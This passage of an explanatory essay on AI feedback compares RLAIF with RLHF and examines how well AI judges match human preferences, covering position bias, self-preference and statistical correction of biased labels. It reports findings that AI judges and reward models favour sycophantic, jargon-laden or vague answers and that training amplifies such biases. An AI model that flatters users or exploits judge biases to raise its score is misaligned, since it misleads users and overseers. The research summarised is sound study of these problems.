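Dong and colleagues did this with three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (judgements of chatbots' answers). When they represented the options in more detail, there was an increase in the part of the error that no single score could remove, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. This suggests that real preferences contain conflicts that a score can't represent. But a poor fit doesn't always change which option wins, so we can't tell from the size of the error how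 many prompts would get a different answer under another rule.

The same question applies to public rankings of chatbots. Chatbot Arena fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to visitors' votes, and it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues warn that such a ranking can be very sensitive to which models are compared. In the colours example, doubling the number of contests between red and blue erased red's lead. They ask whether maximal lotteries would give a more accurate ranking, but leave the answer to future work.

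A direct test would need many people to judge all the pairs among the same few answers. Most preference datasets record only one person's opinion of each pair, so they can't be used for this. The shared prompts in Community Alignment come closer, but a majority of six to four among ten people could easily be due to chance.

A developer could run a smaller check on its own data by having a few hundred annotators judge every pair among four answers to some contested prompts. It could then compare the percentages with those its reward model predicts. If the model predicts that 58% will prefer an answer that only 40% choose, the developer's method favors an answer that most annotators rejected, and the developer can decide whether it intended that result.

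## How well do AI judges match human judgement?

Paying a few hundred people to compare every pair of answers is too expensive to do often, but an AI judge can do it cheaply. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that comparing two summaries cost about 6 cents with GPT-4 and 67 cents with a human annotator, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the judge. The saving is only worthwhile if the judge's choices can replace people's.

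Researchers can count how often an AI judge and a person pick the same answer. They can also train one model on AI labels and another on human labels, and ask people which model gives better answers. Or they can look for features, such as flattery, that the judge rewards and people don't, because training amplifies anything that reliably raises the score.

A judge can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose two judges each disagree with people on 20% of comparisons, but one errs at random while the other always errs by choosing the more flattering answer. Only training on the second judge's choices would lead a model to flatter.

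### RLAIF and RLHF side by side

Lee and colleagues, at Google, compared AI and human labels on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. The human labels came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic published. The researchers had PaLM 2 L, a large Google language model, label the same pairs of answers. They trained a reward model on each set of labels and used it to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2. People then ranked the trained models' answers alongside those of a baseline, the small model before reinforcement learning.

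| Task | RLAIF preferred to baseline | RLHF preferred to baseline | RLAIF preferred to RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71% | 73% | 50% |
| Helpful replies | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF are small enough to be due to chance. On the third task, people rated each reply separately and found 88% of the RLAIF model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the RLHF model and 64% for the baseline.

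RLAIF and RLHF both made the summaries longer, and people often favour longer ones. When the researchers adjusted for length, RLAIF's win rate over the baseline on summaries fell from 71% to 59%, and RLHF's fell from 73% to 61%. More than half of the apparent improvement came from length, but the two methods were still about equal.

This is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones on everyday tasks like these. The result on harmless replies is harder to interpret, because a curt refusal also counts as harmless. The researchers also relied partly on a language model's verdicts to choose the final version of each model, including the RLHF ones, so the human side of the comparison was not entirely free of AI judgement.

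### High agreement, better model?

With the best prompts, PaLM 2 L agreed with annotators on 78% of the summaries, 69% of the helpful replies and 72% of the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73% to 77% agreement among annotators. This comparison favors PaLM 2 L, because the researchers had kept only the summaries on which an annotator was highly confident, and those are presumably easier to judge.

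They also tried smaller judges on the summaries. To check for position bias, they swapped the order of the two summaries and counted how often the judge picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary.

| Judge | Agreed with annotators | Stuck with the same position |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |

PaLM 2 XS agreed with human judgements 15 percentage points less often than PaLM 2 L. Yet people preferred the model trained on its labels to the baseline 68% of the time, which is not significantly below the 71% for the model trained on PaLM 2 L's labels.

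The link between agreement and results was also weak for the reward models. Those trained on human labels were better at predicting new human labels on all three tasks, by two to eight points, but the models trained with them were no better. The researchers also had the AI judge label the summaries twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a detailed prompt that asked it to reason first. The reward model from the plain prompt predicted human choices better (77.9% against 74.2%), but people preferred the summaries of the model trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that finding out whether a reward model is useful requires training a model with it and asking people about the result.

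### Copying the judge's answers instead

A developer with access to a strong model can use it as a judge, or can have it write answers and train a weaker model to imitate them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suspected that imitation would work just as well. Developers of open models had often trained them to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then used the stronger GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers. Some of the improvement from the second step might have come simply from switching to a stronger model.

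The researchers tested this on several open base models, using the same prompts for each. Comparisons by GPT-4 improved models that had learned from GPT-3.5, often by more than ten percentage points. But models that imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better without any comparisons. When GPT-4 provided both the answers and the comparisons, the comparisons added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

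One explanation is that comparisons can only reward answers the judge is shown. Sharma and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 possible answers, in which a strong model's answers typically ranked around the 80th percentile and a weak model's around the 40th. Learning from comparisons improved the weak model, but it still did worse than a model that imitated the strong one, because it rarely produced an excellent answer for the judge to reward.

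Comparisons also save less effort with an AI judge than with people. A language model may need more computation to compare two answers than to write one, because it has to read both. Sharma and colleagues therefore warn against applying their result to RLHF.

The evaluation used no human judges. GPT-4 scored the models that had imitated GPT-4, and Claude scored those that had imitated Claude, so a judge biased towards its own style would have favoured imitation. A company training the strongest model available also has no better model to imitate. Lee and colleagues got an improvement without a stronger judge by having a small PaLM 2 model score its own helpful replies from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time. A gap in strength between the judge and the model being imitated can't explain that result, though it probably explains much of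 what open models gained from GPT-4's feedback.

### Judges and people in 2026

More recent work also finds that people and AI judges favour the same trained model, though not equally often. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a blind comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning. By majority vote, four AI judges preferred the trained model's answer 63.3% of the time and the original's 13.3%, with the rest ties. Human annotators, also by majority vote, preferred the trained model 50.7% of the time and the original 8.7%, leaving about 41% as ties.

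Excluding ties, the AI judges preferred the trained model 83% of the time, and people preferred it 85% of the time. The judges and people agreed about which model was better, but the judges often found a difference where people found none. A developer who relied on the judges' win rate alone would overestimate how many answers had noticeably improved. The human check was small and used non-experts. It also compared the trained model only with the model it was trained from, so it doesn't show whether human labels would have worked better.

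*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment, which used only an AI judge's labels to make a tiny model sound more like natural speech. After training on 89 pairs, the model won 18 of 24 blind comparisons with its earlier version, lost two and tied four. With so few comparisons, this is weak evidence for AI feedback. The experiment is more informative about the judge, which gave the same verdict in both orders on only about 80% to 83% of pairs, close to the 82% for PaLM 2 L in 2023. The researchers sensibly trained only on pairs where the verdicts matched, but this discards close calls along with the judge's mistakes.

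### Agreement on contested questions

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. Matching that rate is a low standard on contested questions, where people often disagree.

Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every question. Two people chosen at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An AI judge that always picks the majority's answer will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, so it will seem to do better than a human. A judge that matches the human rate of 58% picks the minority's answer on 30% of the questions. If people split 95 to 5, as they might on a simple matter of fact, a judge that matches the human rate picks the minority's answer on only 5% of them.

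Agreement should therefore be lower on contested questions even if the judge is excellent, and a single average can hide this. Lee and colleagues' figures seem to fit this pattern, since agreement was higher for summaries than for helpful replies. But they had filtered only the summaries for confidence, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the tasks. A better test would sort the pairs by how evenly people split on them and report how often the judge agreed with the majority in each group.

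Personal questions further limit how well an AI judge can match human judgement. If 70% of users want blunt advice about a brother's unpaid loan and 30% want patience, a judge given only the question can predict an individual user's choice at most 70% of the time. To do better, it would need information about the user. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that people with unusual opinions tend to be the hardest to predict.

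### Flattery, fluff and fog

To find out which features sway a judge, researchers can change one feature of an answer and leave the rest alone. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrite it again as a plainer version for comparison. They had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature.

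Four reward models, all trained on a popular collection of public comparisons, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs across the five exaggerated features. People slightly disliked these features, which had an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices, while a reward model clearly favoured them, with an average correlation of +0.36.

Some of the problem may have started in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the label favoured the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. After training on such data, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. Training may have turned a slight preference for jargon in the labels into a strong one in the reward models, although the rewritten answers also made the jargon more obvious to people than it usually is.

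Bharadwaj and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The study's reward models chose it about as often as people did. Replacing human annotators with one of these AI judges would have made the labels worse, at least on sycophancy. Newer models have since superseded these judges, and the test used crude flattery, such as congratulating the user on an insightful question, so the gap may be a different size for current models or subtler flattery.

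Training can greatly amplify such a bias. Suppose people are evenly divided between a plain answer and a flattering one, but the judge picks the flattering one 80% of the time. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the drift penalty is β = 0.1, the trained model will give the flattering answer about a million times as often as the plain one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the reward models' faults by training them on extra pairs of answers in which the one with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements on vagueness and jargon, but it rose slightly on sycophancy and list formatting. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, so a developer using only that benchmark would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

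### Do judges favour their own writing?

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* also lists a preference for their own outputs among the known biases of AI judges. This is harder to establish than a preference for length. If GPT-4 picks its own answer over a rival's 70% of the time, its answers may simply be better. To test for bias, researchers need to compare the judge's choices with people's choices on the same pairs. If people choose GPT-4's answers 60% of the time, the judge's excess is ten percentage points. Even that excess might come from a preference for long answers or lists, which GPT-4 also writes. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could have another model rewrite both answers in the same style and see whether the excess disappears.

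An AI judge's preference for its own writing does little harm when the same model wrote both answers, as is usual in RLAIF, because neither answer has an advantage. This bias can't easily explain GPT-4o's preference for sycophancy, since GPT-4o wrote both versions in that test. The bias matters more when the two answers come from different sources. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, one answer in each pair came from the model that the student was imitating, and in some runs that model was also the judge.

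Developers can reduce the risk by using different models to produce and judge the work. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents that does this. Three judges scored each attempt, and the researchers took the median. This prevents a judge from marking its own work, but models from different companies can still have similar preferences.

### Why more AI labels don't remove a bias

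Suppose people choose the blunter of two answers about family quarrels in 40% of pairs, but an AI judge chooses it in 55%. A developer who used the judge to estimate how often people prefer the blunter answer would overestimate by 15 percentage points.

| Labels | Expected result | Typical random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the AI judge | 55% | 5 points | 16 points |
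| 10,000 from the AI judge | 55% | 0.5 points | 15 points |
| 100 from people | 40% | 5 points | 5 points |

Collecting a hundred times as many AI labels cuts the random error to a tenth but hardly changes the total error, so the developer only becomes more certain of the wrong answer. A hundred human labels do far better than 10,000 AI labels and cost less, at $67 compared with $600 using Lee and colleagues' prices.

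If the judge's mistakes were random, more labels would help. This may be why PaLM 2 XS's labels were good enough to train a decent summariser. Many of its mistakes depended on which summary came first, and the researchers had it judge each pair in both orders, so much of that error would have cancelled out.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. A panel of the three judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested would probably still favour sycophancy, since all three companies' models seem to favour it.

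Asking one judge repeatedly has the same limitation. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 L reason about each pair of summaries up to 16 times and averaged its answers. Sixteen attempts were no better than four, and both did worse than a single attempt in which the model always chose its most likely next word. The randomness needed to produce different attempts seems to have made the reasoning worse.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

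A developer can measure the judge's bias by having people label some of the same pairs. Suppose people label 500 of the 10,000 pairs about family quarrels. On those 500, the judge chooses the blunter answer 56% of the time and people choose it 41%, a difference of 15 points. Subtracting those 15 points from the judge's 55% on the full set gives 40%, the correct figure.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to training. One of their two methods modifies DPO:

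1. Calculate the usual training penalty on all the AI labels.
2. On the pairs that people have also labelled, calculate the penalty once with the AI labels and once with the human labels.
3. Subtract the difference between those two penalties from the penalty in step 1.
4. Train the language model to minimise the result.

If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, the developer gives more weight to those that resemble the AI-labelled ones. The other method estimates people's preferences directly and doesn't need the Bradley–Terry formula.

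The AI labels add less when the judge and people disagree more often. In Xia and colleagues' bound for the DPO method, the part of the error due to having few human labels is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is the rate of disagreement and n is the number of human labels. In the example, if the judge and people disagree on 25% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a typical error of 2.2 points, no better than using the 500 human labels alone. If they disagree on only 7% of pairs and the judge's bias is five points, the typical error falls to 1.3 points, about what 1,500 human labels would give. PaLM 2 L disagreed with annotators on 22% to 31% of pairs. At rates like these, the simple correction removes the bias, but the AI labels may add little beyond the human labels used to correct them.

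Xia and colleagues tested the DPO method on datasets of human comparisons. They flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI judge, then restored the human labels on a fifth of the pairs. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with reference answers from the datasets.

| Training | Win rate on summaries | Win rate on dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.8% | 44.0% |
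| Mixed labels, uncorrected | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| Mixed labels, corrected | 78.8% | 67.1% |
| Human labels for every pair | 80.4% | 68.0% |

The correction recovers nearly all of the loss, but more labels would reduce the error from random flips anyway, unlike a bias towards long answers or flattery. The main comparisons also leave out a model trained only on the fifth of the labels that came from humans, so we can't tell how much the AI labels contributed.

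A more realistic test used two language models, with the better one standing in for people. The two models agreed on 78% of summary comparisons, the same rate as PaLM 2 L and its annotators. Xia and colleagues used their other method in this test, and it raised the win rate only from 77.6% to 79.0%. Giving the "human" labels extra weight raised it to 82.4%, close to the 84.3% from using "human" labels for every comparison. The test could not detect any bias the two models shared, because it treated the better model's labels as correct.

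The correction requires the human-labelled pairs to include the kinds of answers that the judge labelled, because weighting cannot correct for an answer that people never saw. The DPO method also assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula holds. Most importantly, both methods treat the human labels as the truth, so if annotators favour confident errors, the correction will teach the model to make them.

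### When the annotator is the one who is wrong

Defenders of AI judges can reply that this last assumption is false, so disagreement with people is weak evidence against a judge. Annotators contradict themselves and approve many wrong answers when short of time.

Choosing an AI judge by how often it agrees with human annotators can favor the less accurate judge. Suppose each comparison has a correct answer, annotators find it 80% of the time, one judge finds it 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. That judge will agree with the annotators on only 74% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A second judge that always gave the annotators' answer would be right only 80% of the time but agree with them 100% of the time.

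Lee and colleagues' results on harmless replies suggest that an AI judge isn't always at fault when it disagrees with human labels. Their judge disagreed with Anthropic's crowdworkers on more than a quarter of the comparisons, yet the model trained on its labels (RLAIF) produced fewer replies that new evaluators considered harmful than the model trained on the crowdworkers' labels (RLHF). If the judge had been at fault in every disagreement, its labels should have trained a worse model. On summarization, the researchers noticed that the RLHF model sometimes invented details, such as the writer's age, when the RLAIF model did not. But RLAIF summaries were sometimes less fluent, and a small blind comparison found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

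When the judge and annotators disagree, developers can find out who is wrong by giving the disputed pairs to a new panel with more time, better tools or more expertise. The panel shouldn't know which answer the judge chose. If it sides with the judge on 60 of 100 disputed pairs, most of the disagreement comes from the annotators' mistakes. The panel should also review some pairs on which the judge and annotators agreed, to find mistakes they share. Lee and colleagues think experts trained to apply strict policies should remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

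Clear instructions would make the panel more reliable. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, two annotators who followed written rubrics had agreement scores of 0.71 to 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Those scores are high, but both annotators could still make the same mistake, or the rubric could be wrong.

Developers can run some tests without a panel to decide which answer is better. They can insert a false date into one of two otherwise identical answers and compare how often the judge and the annotators miss it. They can also reverse the order of the answers, or change only the opinion that the user expresses before asking a factual question. If either of these last two changes alters the judge's verdict, the judge has made a mistake, regardless of which answer people would have chosen.

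These tests work when a question has a factual answer or a standard to apply. They are less useful when the developer wants to know what a community thinks, because an expert panel can't overrule the community about its own opinions. The developer can only check whether the first group of annotators was typical of the community. If a new random sample of 100 people again splits 70 to 30 over the brother's loan, and the judge predicts 95 to 5, its prediction is wrong even if it gives excellent reasons for recommending bluntness.
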